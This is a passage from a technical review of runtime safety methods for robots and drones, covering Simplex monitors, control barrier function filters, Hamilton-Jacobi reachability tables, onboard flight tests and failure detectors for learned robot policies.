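Real fallbacks and monitors will rarely meet the last two conditions in full. A weak fallback cannot make the machine unsafe but can make it much less useful, because the monitor will override good commands when the fallback fails to find an escape.

### Robots crossing a circle

Sheikhi and colleagues first tested the architecture on simulated robots that start on a circle of radius 10 and have to swap sides without coming within 1.7 units of each other. Both controllers use model-predictive control. The policy drives the robots towards their targets, and the fallback drives them out of the circle. Each proposed sequence consists of one policy command, ten fallback commands and a final command to coast. The monitor checks that the robots keep their distance throughout the sequence and that their final headings do not cross, which means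 they can coast forever without colliding.

With seven robots, the fallback once produced a plan in which two paths crossed. The monitor rejected it, and the stored sequence brought all seven to safety. In a run with 12 robots, the monitor rejected ten proposals. All the robots arrived, and no two came closer to each other than 1.724.

A monitor that has to allow for uncertainty cannot rely on a single simulation and has to calculate a reachable set during operation. The team's monitor used zonotopes, shapes made by stretching and shearing a box, which a computer can push through linear equations with little computation. For seven robots with 28 state variables in all, the check took about 1.5 milliseconds with sensor error and 2 milliseconds with disturbances. The control step was 300 milliseconds, and the team ran the check in Python on a laptop with a 2.7 GHz Xeon processor.

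Those times are encouraging, but a stored sequence's commands are fixed in advance, so they do not correct for errors as a normal controller would. If each robot's speed is uncertain by 0.1, its position after the 12 commands is uncertain by a further 0.36. A longer sequence has a larger reachable set, which makes the monitor more likely to reject a plan that would have worked. The coasting at the end is also harder to prove safe, because small disturbances could in principle push two robots back together.

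Crowding was a bigger problem than computing time. In the basic design, one conflict between two robots makes every robot revert to the stored plan and head out of the circle. The policy then regains control, the robots converge and the conflict returns. Sheikhi and colleagues compare this to a livelock, where a system stays active without making progress.

Their remedy is command blending. When a proposal fails the check, the monitor replaces one robot's commands with its stored ones and checks again. If the new combination also fails, the monitor does the same for a second robot, and so on. In the worst case every robot ends up on the stored plan, which is already known to be safe. With n robots, this may take up to n extra checks. The table shows the average share of robots that came close to their targets within 200 steps.

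| Robots | All revert together | Command blending |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 42% | 100% |
| 12 | 8% | 99% |
| 13 | 0% | 94% |
| 14 | 0% | 88% |
| 15 | 0% | 80% |
| 16 | 0% | 59% |

If the settings were the same, the successful run with 12 robots was unusually lucky. The safety theorem holds in every row of the table, but it does not guarantee that any robot will arrive.

### F-16s with an unproven collision-avoidance system

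The second case study used simulated F-16s with 16 state variables each. The policy sends each aircraft straight across a circle, so without intervention they would all meet at the center. The fallback is a set of neural networks based on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original system was a lookup table of hundreds of gigabytes, and the networks are a compressed, imperfect copy of it. The networks handle one intruder at a time, so Sheikhi and colleagues had each aircraft run them against every other aircraft and follow the advice for the closest one. Every aircraft started with a stored plan to fly in clockwise circles forever.

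With three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet of each other, well inside the 500 feet that counts as a near mid-air collision. Black-Box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but overcautious, keeping the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them pass at 1,600 feet and stay closer to their direct routes. With 15 aircraft and 240 state variables, the networks alone were unsafe again, while the monitor kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

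Engineers could change the safety distance just by editing a number in the monitor. In the original system, they would have to recalculate the table and retrain the networks.

These results are impressive given that both controllers make mistakes, but the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the simulation. Sheikhi and colleagues consider reachability analysis currently intractable for large nonlinear systems, so the monitor simulated only one possible future for each plan, without accounting for gusts or errors in the model.

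Speed could be a problem too. On the same laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. If the laptop simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it would run less than four times faster than real time. In the two seconds between decisions, it could simulate only about seven seconds of flight, whereas crossing the circle takes almost two minutes. A real monitor would probably need faster code or several processor cores. Otherwise it would keep timing out, and Sheikhi and colleagues say their architecture is unsuitable for systems where that happens often.

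### Preparing the recoverable region in advance

Some recent designs move the computationally heavy reachability analysis to design time. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, did this for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. They do prove their fallback safe, but they use software for most of the proof. The fallback is a standard path-following controller, and the state has just two variables, the robot's distance from the path and its heading error.

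The fallback's ability to recover depends on how sharply the path bends. A monitor with one safe region for all curvatures would have to assume the worst bend everywhere, so the team divided the possible curvatures into narrow ranges. For each range, the software splits the state space into cells and calculates the reachable set from each. It keeps a cell if the robot would stay within 1 metre and reach a central region where the fallback is stable. This took about 100 minutes per fallback on a laptop. During operation, the monitor estimates the curvatures ahead and checks whether the robot's predicted state lies in a cell that is safe for all of them.

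The robot also has two versions of the fallback. The slower one can recover from more states, and the faster one usually recovers sooner. The policy stays in control as long as either version could recover. In simulation, this let the robot stray an average of 0.44 metres from the path before the monitor switched, a modest gain over the 0.41 and 0.39 metres with each fallback alone.

The lookup uses little of the 50-millisecond control period. Over 81,749 checks on the robot's 35-watt Intel Core i7, it took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. The worst case is almost 150 times the average, and Jäger and colleagues say the gap needs investigating.

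The proved limit did not always hold on the real robot. In 4,000 simulated runs with the same equations as the proof, the team reversed the policy's steering for three seconds, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. The monitor predicted only one control period ahead in these runs, and the same setting allowed deviations of up to 11.44 metres on the real robot. When the monitor predicted ten periods ahead and both fallbacks were available, the real robot still broke the limit three times in 43 interventions. It stayed within the limit in every configuration only when the monitor predicted 15 periods ahead. The equations leave out effects such as wheel slip, so the team had to set the safety margin by experiment. The monitor also depends on an accurate estimate of the curvature, and the smoothing that removes noise from this estimate can hide a sharp bend.

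Berrueta and colleagues reduce the work at design time by proving the fallback only near one planned escape path. They call the region around this path a recovery tube. If x_r is where the machine should be on the escape path at this moment, the check during operation is

½ (x − x_r)ᵀP(x − x_r) ≤ E_max

which is the pendulum's instability index with a moving centre. In their simulation, a quadrotor flew past an obstacle of uncertain size. The policy's plan assumed a much smaller obstacle than the real one, and the escape path assumed the largest possible. Software verified the tubes in advance by checking 351,654 cells. The drone reached the goal safely in all 20 trials.

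These tubes allowed at most 8 centimetres of deviation from the escape path, so the policy had little room before the monitor took over. The proof also assumes that disturbances are weak enough for the fallback to overcome. In the trials, some gusts exceeded the level that the theorem covers, but the drone still stayed inside its tube.

### Checking a neural certificate where the machine is going

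Instead of calculating a recoverable region, engineers can train a neural network, called a neural certificate, to describe a safe region. The network assigns each state x a number, B(x), that should be negative in every unsafe state. If B(x) also never drops below zero as the machine moves, a machine that starts with B(x) ≥ 0 stays safe. The network is not proof of safety until someone has verified that it meets both conditions.

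Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, studied certificates for one satellite approaching another. An existing tool took 50 seconds to verify a network with two layers of eight neurons, but had not finished after two hours on a network with eight layers of 16 neurons. Most of that effort goes into checking states that the satellite will never visit, so Henzinger and colleagues verify at run time, checking only the states the satellite could reach soon.

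Their monitor looks ahead by 2ε + h, where ε is the time between observations and h is the time the emergency response needs. As in SOTER, the period is doubled to cover two delays, which here are the time a check takes and the wait for the next result. They prove that a positive result guarantees that the certificate's conditions will hold for a further h if the predicted region contains the satellite's true path, the verification method is correct and every check finishes within ε.

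The check is manageable because these networks are piecewise linear, meaning the state space divides into many small regions and the network is linear inside each one. If the satellite could reach an unsafe state within the look-ahead time, the monitor finds a nearby region where B is zero, checks the conditions there with linear inequalities, and works outwards through the neighbouring regions.

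In simulation, the average check took less than 16 milliseconds of a 100-millisecond control interval, even when it covered the next 20 seconds. But the theorem applies only if every check finishes on time, and Henzinger and colleagues warn that checks can take longer near the certificate's boundary, where there are more regions to verify.

Looking further ahead also produces more alarms. For a network that the existing tool had found faulty, the monitor raised an alarm in 5 of 323 runs when looking 4 seconds ahead and in 181 at 20 seconds. An alarm means the certificate fails somewhere the satellite could go, though the satellite may never go there. The monitor also does not supply a safe command, so the machine still needs an emergency response that works within h.

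### Learning how hard the air pushes

All of these methods need a limit on the disturbances, and engineers who don't know it have to assume a worst-case limit. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) let the software learn the limit in flight, so one more assumption moves from design time to run time. They flew a Crazyflie drone through a model canyon in their laboratory. As the canyon narrows, air from the propellers bounces off the walls and disturbs the drone more.

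A simple regression model uses recent states, commands and disturbances to predict the mean μ and standard deviation σ of future disturbances. The monitor then uses zonotopes to calculate the set of states the drone could reach under the policy's command, assuming the disturbances stay between μ − 3σ and μ + 3σ. It accepts the command if this set touches no obstacle and the drone could return to its current state from anywhere in the set. Otherwise, a conventional controller supplies the command.

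The team made five flights with the learned limits and five with fixed worst-case ones. In the canyon, the monitor classified 63.1% of the policy's commands as safe with the learned limits and 25.0% with the fixed ones. The policy trained during these flights, skipping a training step whenever the monitor overrode it, so it also completed more training steps with the learned limits.

The higher figure means the monitor became less cautious, which is an improvement only if the learned limits are right. Even if the disturbances followed a normal distribution exactly, about one value in 370 would fall outside three standard deviations. This drone's position controller runs at 50 steps a second, so that could happen about every seven seconds. One such value need not cause a crash, but the limits no longer cover the worst case. Hadjiloizou and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not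 cover sudden events such as a person pushing the drone.

The monitor ran on a separate computer with an AMD Ryzen 7 processor, not on the drone, and a motion-capture system measured the drone's position. The conventional controller that takes over is also a weak point. The monitor checks that some series of commands could bring the drone back, but this controller might not produce that series, because the team designed it for still air and did not prove it safe. Black-Box Simplex avoids this problem by storing the commands that passed the check.

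## Can a monitor correct a command instead of taking over?

If a policy accelerates slightly too hard towards a wall, a Simplex monitor switches to the fallback controller, which brakes fully even if easing off would have been enough. A safety filter instead changes the command only as much as needed to keep the system safe.

Hobbs and colleagues simulated both designs on a vehicle whose controller always commands full acceleration towards a boundary. The Simplex versions switched abruptly from full acceleration to full braking, while the filters reduced the acceleration gradually but were slightly more cautious.

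### A limit on how fast safety may shrink

Most filters rely on a control barrier function, h(x). This is a number calculated from the state x that is positive inside a safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The simplest rule would be that h must not fall when it is zero. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this is impractical, because the rule would apply only exactly on the boundary. Filters therefore apply a condition everywhere in the safe set:

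dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. h may fall quickly when it is large, but the permitted rate of fall approaches zero as h does. If h always falls as fast as the condition permits, it follows the curve h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. With α = 2 per second, for example, h takes at least 0.35 seconds to halve. A machine that starts in the safe set therefore stays there as long as the condition holds.

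The filter has to turn this into a limit on the command u. For most robots, the state changes at a rate f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes how the machine moves by itself and g how the command affects it. By the chain rule, the condition becomes

∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u ≥ −αh(x)

where ∇h lists how much h changes with each state variable. At any given moment, everything here except u is a known number, so the condition is a linear inequality. It divides the possible commands with a straight line, or a flat plane in higher dimensions, and permits those on one side.

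### Braking towards a wall

Crenshaw's car can brake at b = 3 metres per second squared, so at speed v it needs v²/2b metres to stop. If it is d metres from the wall, a natural choice for h is the distance it has to spare:

h = d − v²/2b

Let a be the commanded acceleration towards the wall, with negative values for braking. The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate a, so dh/dt = −v − va/b. Putting this into the barrier condition and solving for a gives

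a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

The table shows this limit for a car moving at 3 metres per second, with α = 2. Suppose the policy always commands an acceleration of 2.

| Distance to wall | Spare distance h | Highest permitted a | Effect on the policy's command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 m | 2.5 m | +2 | None |
| 3.0 m | 1.5 m | 0 | The car coasts |
| 2.5 m | 1.0 m | −1 | The car brakes gently |
| 2.0 m | 0.5 m | −2 | The car brakes harder |
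| 1.5 m | 0 m | −3 | The car brakes fully |

The filter commands full braking only when the car has no distance to spare, and full braking is then just enough. With this h, the required braking never exceeds what the brakes can deliver, because the engineer accounted for their strength when defining h.

If a slope or a gust could add as much as 0.5 to the acceleration, the condition has to hold for every disturbance in that range. The engineer would calculate h as if the maximum braking deceleration were only 2.5, and would also subtract 0.5 from the limit on a.

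A larger α makes the filter intervene later and more sharply. With α = 10, it would not change the policy's command until the car was 2 metres from the wall. But the proof requires the condition to hold at every moment, while a real filter checks it once per period. At 2 metres, this filter still allows an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. If the car keeps that up for 0.1 seconds, it will be 1.69 metres from the wall and moving at 3.2 metres per second, but it will need 1.71 metres to stop.

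Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* that a filter can break its limits between samples in this way. They point to stricter versions of the condition that prevent it. A smaller α or a shorter period would also help.

### Finding the nearest permitted command

The car has only one command, so the filter just takes the smaller of the policy's acceleration and the limit. A drone has several commands at once, and finding the nearest permitted combination is a small optimisation problem called a quadratic program:

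minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u ≥ −αh(x)

where u_des is the policy's command. If any command meets the condition, there is exactly one nearest to u_des. With a single condition, no solver is necessary. Rahmadiansah (2026), in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments under Acceleration Limits*, writes the condition as A·u ≥ B and gives the answer directly. If u_des already satisfies it, the filter changes nothing. Otherwise the command becomes

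u = u_des + A(B − A·u_des)/‖A‖²

For a drone near one round obstacle, A points directly away from the obstacle, so the correction pushes the drone outwards and doesn't change the sideways acceleration the policy commanded.

Each further obstacle or limit adds another inequality, and filters then usually call a general-purpose solver. Mestres and colleagues warn that aircraft engineers would have to certify such a solver for every possible flight scenario, and that it might return its answer late or make numerical errors. They derive a formula that handles any number of inequalities, provided the filter knows which ones are active, meaning that they restrict the command. The active set seldom changes between steps, so their filter first tries the previous set and checks whether it still gives the right answer. In a simulation of an aircraft's roll and yaw, the filter had to search for a new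 set in only 8 of 3,000 steps.

This saves a lot of computation on average, but the worst-case execution time still includes a search. Rahmadiansah's program instead tests a complete list of candidate commands every time. With three obstacles there are at most 29 candidates, so the work has a known maximum. Rahmadiansah did not time the program on a drone's computer, however.

For hundreds of obstacles, engineers can merge all the conditions into one. Harms, Jacquet and Alexis (2025), in *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions*, use a smooth approximation of the minimum:

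h = −(1/κ) ln Σ e^(−κhᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the barrier function for obstacle i, and κ sets how closely h approximates the smallest hᵢ. h is always a little below the true minimum, so it errs toward safety. On a laptop processor, computing a version of h and its derivatives took about 0.3 milliseconds for 100 obstacle points and 3.4 milliseconds for 10,000.

### When the limit is on position

The car's h depended on its speed as well as its position. Engineers often start with a simpler h, such as the distance d to an obstacle. Then dh/dt = −v, which does not contain the acceleration. The barrier condition becomes v ≤ αd, and the filter has nothing to adjust because no acceleration command can change the car's speed instantly.

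The solution is to apply the condition twice. Define a second function that measures how well the car is keeping to the speed limit:

ψ = dh/dt + α₁h = α₁d − v

As long as ψ stays non-negative, so does h. The rate of change of ψ does depend on the acceleration, so the filter can require dψ/dt ≥ −α₂ψ. For the car, this works out as

a ≤ α₁α₂d − (α₁ + α₂)v

This is called a high-order control barrier function. The guarantee also requires ψ ≥ 0 at the start, so the car must not already be approaching the wall too fast.

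A quadrotor's motors affect its position even less directly. They produce torques that change how fast the drone rotates, the rotation changes its tilt, and the tilt changes the direction in which it accelerates. In *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions*, Liu, İdikut and colleagues (2026) therefore differentiate the distance to an obstacle four times before the torques appear in the equation.

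Earlier filters for quadrotors usually set only the acceleration and left a separate controller to tilt the drone. Liu and colleagues argue that such a filter may command an acceleration that requires a tilt the second controller cannot achieve, and that the drone might even flip over. Their filter sets the torques directly. The total thrust appears in the second derivative of position, before the torques do, so the filter sets the thrust's second derivative and integrates it twice to get the thrust.

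### When no command is permitted

The high-order condition for the car does not account for its braking limit. Suppose α₁ = α₂ = 2, and the car is 2 metres from the wall, moving towards it at 3 metres per second. The condition requires a ≤ −4, but the car can only reach −3. No available command satisfies the condition, even though the car needs only 1.5 metres to stop.

A car can get into this kind of trouble while obeying the filter. If it drives towards the wall at a steady 5 metres per second, the filter starts to act 5 metres from the wall. It brakes very gently at first, but half a second later it needs to brake at 3.7 metres per second squared. Full braking from the moment the filter started to act would have stopped the car in 4.2 metres. At 3 metres per second, the same filter never needs to brake at more than 2.2 metres per second squared, so tests at low speed would not reveal the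 problem.

Rahmadiansah simulated this effect with a drone moving in two dimensions. A conventional tracking controller followed a path that passed three obstacles and ran through the safety zones around two of them. With a maximum acceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared, the filter kept the drone outside the zones. With a maximum of 0.5, no command was permitted at 352 of about 2,200 time steps, and the drone went 1.4 metres into a zone, which put it inside the obstacle. A maximum of 0.75 was enough to keep it out.

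The simulation also had a poor fallback. When no command was permitted, the drone received the tracking controller's command, capped at the acceleration limit, with no collision avoidance. Hobbs and colleagues recommend having a backup controller ready for such cases. Another common remedy is to let the quadratic program break a condition at a large penalty, as Mestres and colleagues do in their aircraft simulation. The filter then always returns a command, but the safety proof does not cover commands that break the condition.

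Avoiding one obstacle may also require the drone to accelerate left while avoiding another requires it to accelerate right. No command then satisfies both requirements, even if the motors are strong enough to meet either one alone.

A more thorough solution is to build the motor limits into h, as in the first version of the car. The machine must then always be able to stay in the set where h ≥ 0 with the motors it has. But finding such a set is the same problem as finding a recoverable region, which is hard for a drone. Engineers can avoid part of this work by simulating a backup controller during flight, or they can calculate the whole set in advance.

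### Filters that simulate a backup

In *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022) built a filter that keeps a drone inside a geofence, an invisible box in the air. In every cycle, the filter simulates what would happen if a backup controller took over immediately and tried to stop the drone. The barrier value h_I is either the lowest safety value along this simulated path or a value for the final speed, whichever is lower. If h_I is at least zero, the backup could still bring the drone almost to a halt inside the box. The filter therefore doesn't need a map of all the states from which the drone could recover.

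A quadratic program could use h_I as its barrier function, but it would need to know how a small change in each state variable would alter the simulated path. With 13 state variables, this means tracking 169 extra quantities along the path. Singletary and colleagues write that this typically takes a desktop-grade processor. They mix the two commands instead:

u = λu_des + (1 − λ)u_backup, with λ = 1 − e^(−βh_I/v⊥)

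Here v⊥ is the drone's speed towards the barrier, and β is a tuning constant. Far from the barrier, λ is nearly 1 and the pilot's command passes through almost unchanged. The pilot's command has a weight of 63% when βh_I/v⊥ is 1 and about 10% when βh_I/v⊥ is 0.1. At h_I = 0, which the drone would have to cross to leave the recoverable region, the backup has full control and keeps the drone inside.

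The mixture is usually not the nearest permitted command. When a pilot flies along the edge of the box, the drone slows down even though there is little danger, because the backup is designed to stop all movement. A quadratic program could remove only the movement towards the barrier. However, in a pendulum simulation, the mixing filter was about ten times faster to evaluate, and it did not oscillate near the boundary as the quadratic program did with aggressive settings.

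Better backups reduce this caution. In *Safe Drone Flight with Time-Varying Backup Controllers*, Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022) let the backup perform a manoeuvre before stopping the drone. They compare this to a heavy truck on a motorway, which has to stay far behind the car in front if it can only brake, but can follow more closely if it can also move into an empty lane. They prove that adding a manoeuvre never shrinks the region in which the drone is safe. The filter simulates only one manoeuvre per cycle, which keeps the computation small. When two drones share airspace, each has to know the other's state and current manoeuvre.

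### Hamilton-Jacobi filters and their memory

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability considers every way of escaping instead of one chosen backup. It assigns each state a value V(x), the smallest safety margin the machine would have if it used the best possible commands from then on. For the car, the best response is full braking, and the closest it would get to the wall is d − v²/2b, so V is the same function as h in the first car example. The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest recoverable region that any fallback could achieve. The tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) explains that the method can also guarantee safety under disturbances of limited size.

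The usual filter leaves the policy alone until V is close to zero, then applies the best escape command. This is close to Simplex switching, but with the largest possible recoverable region. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) also describes a version that combines V with a barrier condition, so the filter can make small corrections instead of taking over.

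For most machines, V has no simple formula, so engineers store it in a table. The figures below assume 50 grid values per state variable and 4 bytes per entry. The last column shows the smallest computer discussed earlier that could hold the table in memory with nothing else stored there.

| State variables | Entries | Memory | Smallest computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 10 KB | Crazyflie |
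| 3 | 125,000 | 500 KB | Pixhawk 6X |
| 4 | 6.25 million | 25 MB | Jetson Orin Nano |
| 5 | 313 million | 1.25 GB | Jetson Orin Nano |
| 6 | 15.6 billion | 62.5 GB | Jetson Thor |
| 12 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | about a billion terabytes | None |

The last row corresponds to a quadrotor. A microcontroller could still use a table for a simplified model that tracks, say, height and vertical speed, but the guarantee would then depend on how well that model matches the real quadrotor. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the practical limit for grids at five or six variables and notes that even small problems take seconds to minutes to calculate. Strictly speaking, a robot that discovers new obstacles would need a new table after every observation.

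*Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver meant to remove this delay by recalculating the table in real time on the robot's graphics processor. The grids are small enough to fit in the processor's fast cache memory. Faster calculation helps with moving obstacles, but each extra variable would still multiply the table's size by 50.

### Filters in flight

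Several teams have flown drones with filters running on board. The table lists the processor that ran each filter and the source of the commands it corrected.

| Test | Processor | Rate | Source of the commands | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singletary and colleagues, geofence | Teensy 4.1 microcontroller | 400 Hz | Human pilot | Stopped 1.7 m short of the barrier after reaching 104 km/h |
| Singletary and colleagues, backup manoeuvres | Teensy 4.1 microcontroller | 100 Hz | A pilot, by the team's description | Drones avoided an obstacle and each other |
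| Harms and colleagues | Jetson Orin NX | 100 Hz | Fixed forward speed, then a person trying to crash | No collisions in two flights |
| Liu and colleagues | Jetson Orin NX | 250 Hz | Model-predictive controller | No collisions in three flights |

The geofence flights are the best evidence that a filter can run on a very small computer. Each calculation took about 350 microseconds of a 2,500-microsecond period on a 10-gram board. The drone reached roughly the same top speed as the MonoRace drone. It began to brake 15 metres from the barrier while the pilot was still trying to fly through it, and decelerated at an average of about three times gravity.

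In another test, the pilot stopped sending commands at a height of 70 metres, as if the radio had failed. The drone fell at up to 60 kilometres per hour before the filter stopped it 1.8 metres above the ground. Singletary and colleagues plot four other flights in which the drone approached a barrier two to four times and never left the box. But the box was fixed and empty, and a satellite receiver with inertial sensors supplied the drone's position, so the filter did not have to detect obstacles.

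The tests with backup manoeuvres used two small consumer drones. A motion-capture system sent them their positions only 20 times a second, and the velocity estimates were very noisy. The microcontroller still maintained its 100 Hz cycle.

Harms and colleagues gave their filter a harder sensing problem, in which the drone mapped its surroundings with its own lidar and the filter used the 400 nearest occupied points. The drone flew along a cluttered corridor at a set speed of 1 metre per second and hovered when it reached a dead end. In a forest, a person deliberately steered it at trees and at the ground. The drone hit nothing, but in the forest the combined barrier value often dropped below zero, which the team attributes to disturbances such as wind. The theorem no longer covers those moments, so the margins around the obstacles were what prevented collisions. The filter also did not account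 for most of the motors' limits.

In *Embedded Safe Reactive Navigation for Multirotors Systems using Control Barrier Functions* (2025), Misyats, Harms and colleagues built a related filter into the PX4 autopilot. The filter corrects acceleration commands using only current range measurements, so it doesn't need a consistent map. They tested it on a small drone in unknown surroundings.

Liu and colleagues' fourth-order filter finished its calculations within its 4-millisecond period, but it ran on a far more powerful computer than the Teensy. Motion capture supplied the drone's state, and the team gave the filter the positions of all nine obstacles. In the closest pass, h fell to 0.003. Liu and colleagues put the remaining distance at about 5.5 centimetres, but their formula for h gives roughly half a centimetre or less, measured to an enlarged safety boundary rather than to the obstacle.

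In *ORN-CBF* (2025), a filter with a learned barrier function ran at 200 Hz on a ground robot's own computer. For a Crazyflie drone, the team ran the filter on a separate computer, and a simple conventional controller supplied the commands.

None of these drone flights filtered a learned policy, so they test the filters but not how a policy would react to correction. When the geofence stopped the racing drone, the pilot noticed and flew away from the fence. The model-predictive controller of Liu and colleagues had no information about the obstacles and kept steering towards its planned path. In 300 simulated flights with the same filter, the drone never collided, but in 39 it stopped at the edge of an obstacle and stayed there. A policy trained without a filter might get stuck in the same way, which is one reason some engineers train the policy with the filter on.

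## How can a small monitor tell that a robot is failing its task?

The simulated drones that stopped at the edge of an obstacle and stayed there were safe but failed their task, and the filter that kept them from colliding could not detect the failure. Robot arms also fail without hitting anything or breaking a limit. Noticing these failures requires a failure detector, a monitor that scores how likely the robot is to be failing its task and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

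### Why a safe region cannot express these failures

In the designs so far, the state covers the machine's own motion and its distance from obstacles. It leaves out the instruction and the objects on the table, which are needed to detect that an arm has picked up the wrong cup, since the arm's joint angles and speeds can be much the same as when it picks up the right one. A motionless arm is also in the same state after a minute as after a second, so no function of that state can distinguish a short pause from a failure.

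Engineers could add the missing variables, such as the elapsed time and the position of every object, but they would then have to define failure separately for every task. Even a complete picture of the scene can be ambiguous. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an object resting on a table. This is normal before the robot reaches for the object, means the grasp missed if the robot has already tried to lift it, and may be correct after the robot has put it down.

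*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) divides failures into two groups. In an erratic failure, the policy's plan keeps changing, for example between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. The robot may hit something, so the monitor has to raise the alarm quickly. In a task-progress failure, the behaviour is steady but wrong: the robot stalls, drifts away or confidently puts an object in the wrong place. The monitor can usually take a little longer to detect these failures.

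### Detectors that read images

The most obvious way to find failures is to look for anything unusual. A detector can learn what the cameras see in successful runs and give unfamiliar scenes a high score. This needs no examples of failure, which are hard and sometimes dangerous to collect.

But a robot can still succeed in an unfamiliar situation. Agia tested this in simulation by changing the size of a box that two robots had to close. The policy succeeded in 41% of those trials. Three detectors that compared the scene with earlier successful runs raised a false alarm in all of these successes, because a box of a new size looks unfamiliar whether or not the robots close it.

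FIPER, the detector in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), therefore combines the novelty of the observations with the uncertainty of the policy's actions. Other teams train on failures as well as successes, so that the detector learns which differences matter. One example is ReAP, which Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, built in two parts. It works as follows:

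1. A general-purpose vision network turns each camera image into a list of features for every small patch.
2. A second network condenses these into a short summary of the scene.
3. A final layer turns the summary into a risk between 0 and 1.
4. A predictor takes the summary and the action chunk that the policy has just proposed, and estimates what the summary will be once the robot has carried out those actions. The same final layer turns this into a future risk.
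5. The monitor raises an alarm if either risk passes its own threshold.

Nobody has to mark the moment when a failure began. During training, the target risk is zero throughout a successful run and climbs steadily from zero to one in a failed run. The proposed actions do contribute something. When the team gave the trained predictor actions from a different run of the same task, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.764 to 0.665. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone, so 0.5 is no better than chance.)

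Zhang and colleagues' detector, Foresight, uses the same idea with a much larger world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change in response to actions. *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) presents a four-billion-parameter model that uses only the camera images and the instruction to identify the current phase of the task, failures and completion. Other software can use its output to decide when to start the next step or try again.

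### Detectors that read proposed actions

A robot often carries out only part of an action chunk before switching to the next, so the unused actions cover the same moments as the start of the new chunk. When the policy is working well, the two sets of actions usually agree.

Agia's detector for erratic failures, called STAC, measures this agreement. At every call, it samples a batch of chunks from the policy instead of one. It calculates a statistical distance between the new batch and the previous one over the period where they overlap, and adds this distance to a running total. STAC raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. It needs a batch because a sound policy may be equally likely to go left or right, so two single samples could differ by chance. The running total lets it catch slight but persistent jitter.

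STAC correctly classified 96% of the simulated box-closing runs. But it caught only 44% of failures in tests dominated by task-progress failures, because a robot that steadily does the wrong thing still has consistent plans. Agia's full monitor, Sentinel, therefore adds a commercial vision-language model that checks a video of the run for progress on the task. Together they caught 93% of these failures, but the false alarm rate was 7 percentage points higher. On a real robot that pushes a chair under a table, STAC alone caught eight of ten failures, the video model caught nine, and the combination caught all ten, with one false alarm in ten successful runs.

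*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) needs no extra samples from the policy. It compares the one chunk that the policy produces anyway with the previous one. It then divides the disagreement by the length of the planned movement, because a centimetre matters more in a slow, precise movement than in a fast one. Sound policies also change their plans occasionally, so the detector smooths its score by giving each new value a weight of only 10%. Smoothing makes the detector slower to react. After a sudden, lasting rise in disagreement, the score takes seven calls to the policy to get halfway to the new level.

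### Detectors that read the policy's activations

A policy's activations are the numbers its layers pass to one another while computing an action. Because the policy has already processed the images and the instruction into these numbers, a detector that uses them as input can be very small.

*SAFE* (2025) describes one such detector, a network of one or two layers that reads the activations just before a VLA's output. The design is based on the observation that activations from failing runs tend to cluster in the same region even when the tasks differ. The detector is trained on both successful and failed runs. The usual measure of performance is AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random failure a higher score than a random success. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect detector reaches 1. Averaged over four simulated test settings, the simpler version of SAFE had an AUROC of 0.81 on tasks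 it was trained on and 0.78 on new ones.

VLA-FAIL's other half reads activations without any failure data. After the policy's training, Seligmann and colleagues run its training data through it once and record the mean μ and the covariance Σ of the activations f, separately for each position in the action chunk. During operation, the score is the largest value over all positions of

(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

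VLA-FAIL measures how far the policy's activations are from their usual centre, giving more weight to deviations in directions where the training data varied little. This measure has the same form as the pendulum's instability index. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either the activations or the action chunks look wrong. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that it can still miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because neither the activations nor the action chunks look unusual in those cases.

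FAIL-Detect, from *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), also looks for departures from successful runs. It learns to score how unusual the policy's situation is. Other teams have run it on both images and activations.

### Setting the threshold on successful runs

A monitor needs a threshold above which a score triggers an alarm. Most of these teams set it with conformal calibration, which uses only successful runs and limits the rate of false alarms without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed.

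In its simplest form, engineers let the robot complete the task n times, write down the highest score in each run, and sort these n values. They then take the k-th lowest as the threshold. If the next successful run is just like the others, its highest score is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 gaps around the sorted values. The probability of a false alarm at any point in that run is therefore at most

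1 − k/(n + 1)

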